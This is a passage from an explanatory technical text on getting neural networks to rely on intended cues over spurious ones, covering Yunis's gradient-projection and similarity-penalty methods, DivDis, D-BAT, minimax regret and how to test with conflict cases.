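Yunis wanted a method that needs no information about the test data at all. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* starts from the observation that a trained layer does much of its work through a few strong directions. The singular value decomposition finds these directions and ranks them by strength. Yunis's procedure has three steps:

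1. Train a network normally and record the three strongest input directions of every layer except the last.
2. Start again from new random weights, and at every step remove the recorded directions from both the gradients and the weights.
3. Record the new network's three strongest directions as well, and repeat.

The second step replaces a layer's gradient *G* with *G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ), where the columns of the matrix *V* are the recorded directions and *I* is the identity matrix.

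Yunis tried this on the joined images of digits and vehicles, with a four-layer network and up to 50 rounds of 2,000 passes through the data. After training, Yunis tested the networks by swapping one half of each image for the corresponding half of an image from the other class. In the first rounds, swapping the digit caused errors on nearly 100% of images and swapping the vehicle changed almost nothing, so the networks used only the digit. In later rounds, swapping the digit caused few errors beyond those the network already made, while swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images.

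The training had therefore shifted reliance from the digit to the photograph without using labelled conflict cases or unlabelled test data. Ordinary test error also rose with each round, because the photographs are harder to classify than the digits.

Two comparisons help explain the result. When Yunis treated all of a layer's weights as one long list and removed the earlier directions from that list, the networks never learned the photographs. A network can easily satisfy this constraint without changing which cues it uses, because the list has so many dimensions. The networks also still ignored the photographs when Yunis trained them with Muon, an optimizer that takes relatively larger steps in a gradient's weaker directions. Muon couldn't help in the linear model of the yellow line either, because the gradient there has only one direction, with colour and shape in a 3 to 1 ratio, so there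 is no weaker direction to strengthen.

Projection would fail in that model too. Removing the 3 to 1 direction leaves only weights in the ratio 1 to −3. Colour's input is three times as large, so the two contributions cancel on every training example and the second network can't fit the data. The joined images avoid this problem because each cue has its own half of the picture. The strongest first-layer directions in the first round were digit detectors with little signal in the photograph half, so blocking them removed one cue and left the other. It is unclear whether projection could separate cues that share pixels, like yellowness and line shape.

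Yunis also trained probes to read the vehicle from the middle layers of five early and five late networks. The probes were right 65.1% of the time for the early networks and 69.3% for the late ones, but the second figure is uncertain by 3.9 points. The swap tests are much stronger evidence than the probes.

### Larger networks

The projection method gained little in larger image networks. Yunis trained ten ResNet18s in sequence on ten classes of small ImageNet photographs, joined their features, and fitted a linear classifier to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

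| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random reruns | 29.8% |
| Projection | 30.4% |
| Similarity penalty | 35.7% |

Projection outperformed simple reruns by only 0.6 points, with uncertainties of 0.3 to 0.4 points on each figure. Yunis suspects that the networks rediscovered the same features in rearranged form, since a permuted copy of a direction can be perpendicular to the original and carry the same information. The projected networks were also about as similar to one another as the random reruns were.

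The method in the last row of the table penalises similarity directly. While a network trains, the method picks an earlier network at random and compares which examples the two networks represent as alike. The similarity measure, CKA, doesn't depend on the order of the units, so rearranging them doesn't lower the penalty. Yunis reports the best of several settings for this method, but a gain of almost 6 points over random reruns is too large to attribute to that choice alone. As with the earlier joined representations, though, better transfer doesn't show that any network relied on more cues.

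None of this carried over to language models. Yunis trained sets of six small transformers on children's stories and tested their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. Random reruns had a loss of 7.68, and the similarity penalty and its variants gave 7.69 to 7.72. Rewarding models for predicting differently from earlier models gave 7.66 to 7.69. Giving extra weight to words that earlier models got wrong or were unsure about gave 7.65 or 7.66. With uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.05, there was no clear gain.

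The similarity penalty made the language models' internal representations different, but the gradients of the prediction task remained very similar across models. This suggests to Yunis that the models had rearranged their representations without changing what they computed. These were small models trained on simple text, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Making the target win, or keeping both cues available

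Correctly labelled conflict cases and minimax regret training both push a single network towards the target, whereas disagreement, projection and similarity penalties produce several networks or heads that may rely on different cues. Someone still has to choose among these candidates using other information, because they all fit the training data. The 16 labels requested in DivDis are for conflict cases, so the method still needs labelled conflict cases, but far fewer of them.

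Averaging the candidates doesn't settle which cue to follow either. In the two-cue model, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which produces a tie on the yellow gem. Large dropout, joined representations and spectral decoupling can also leave a network relying on both cues.

A tie can still serve as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four networks on five classes of photographs and tested them on unfamiliar classes. Ordinary sets often gave their answers probabilities above 0.9, while D-BAT sets mostly gave theirs probabilities below 0.7. On familiar classes, the D-BAT sets were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary sets. A system could pass inputs that get uncertain answers to a person, whose labels could then be added to the training data as conflict cases.

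| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost | Does it settle which cue the network follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add conflict cases | Correct labels or rewards for them | Collecting them, and some ordinary accuracy | Yes, given enough of them |
| Minimax regret | A generator that can produce conflict levels, and a reliable reward | Running levels without training on them | Yes, for levels it can find |
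| DivDis | Unlabelled inputs where the cues come apart | About twice the computation per step | Only after a choice based on further information |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled inputs where the cues mostly conflict | A full training run for each extra network | Only after a choice based on further information |
| Projection or similarity penalty | No extra data | A full training run for each round | No |

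### Checking that the remedy worked

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to success, since it often falls slightly when the remedy works. The main check is performance on conflict cases not used in training, preferably built in a different way. For example, an agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level should also be tested with coins near the start. The result should be compared with that of an agent that ignores the target, as with the invisible coin, and should hold across several seeds.

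Reporting results for each position shows where an agent fails, which an average does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their agents in one maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 places. The agents succeeded in more of these places as the training method improved or the share of separating levels grew.

If the designer wants the network to stop using the proxy altogether, swapping the proxy while holding the target fixed should leave both the scores and the decisions nearly unchanged.

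In disagreement methods, two heads can disagree without either following the target, and Benoit and colleagues prove that adding more heads does not guarantee that one will. For a test set of *n* inputs with two labels, there are 2*n* − 1 predictors that each fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the test inputs, and get at most half of them right. Choosing from such a set with a few labels will still produce a "best" head, so the chosen head must also pass the same swap tests on conflict cases not used to choose it.
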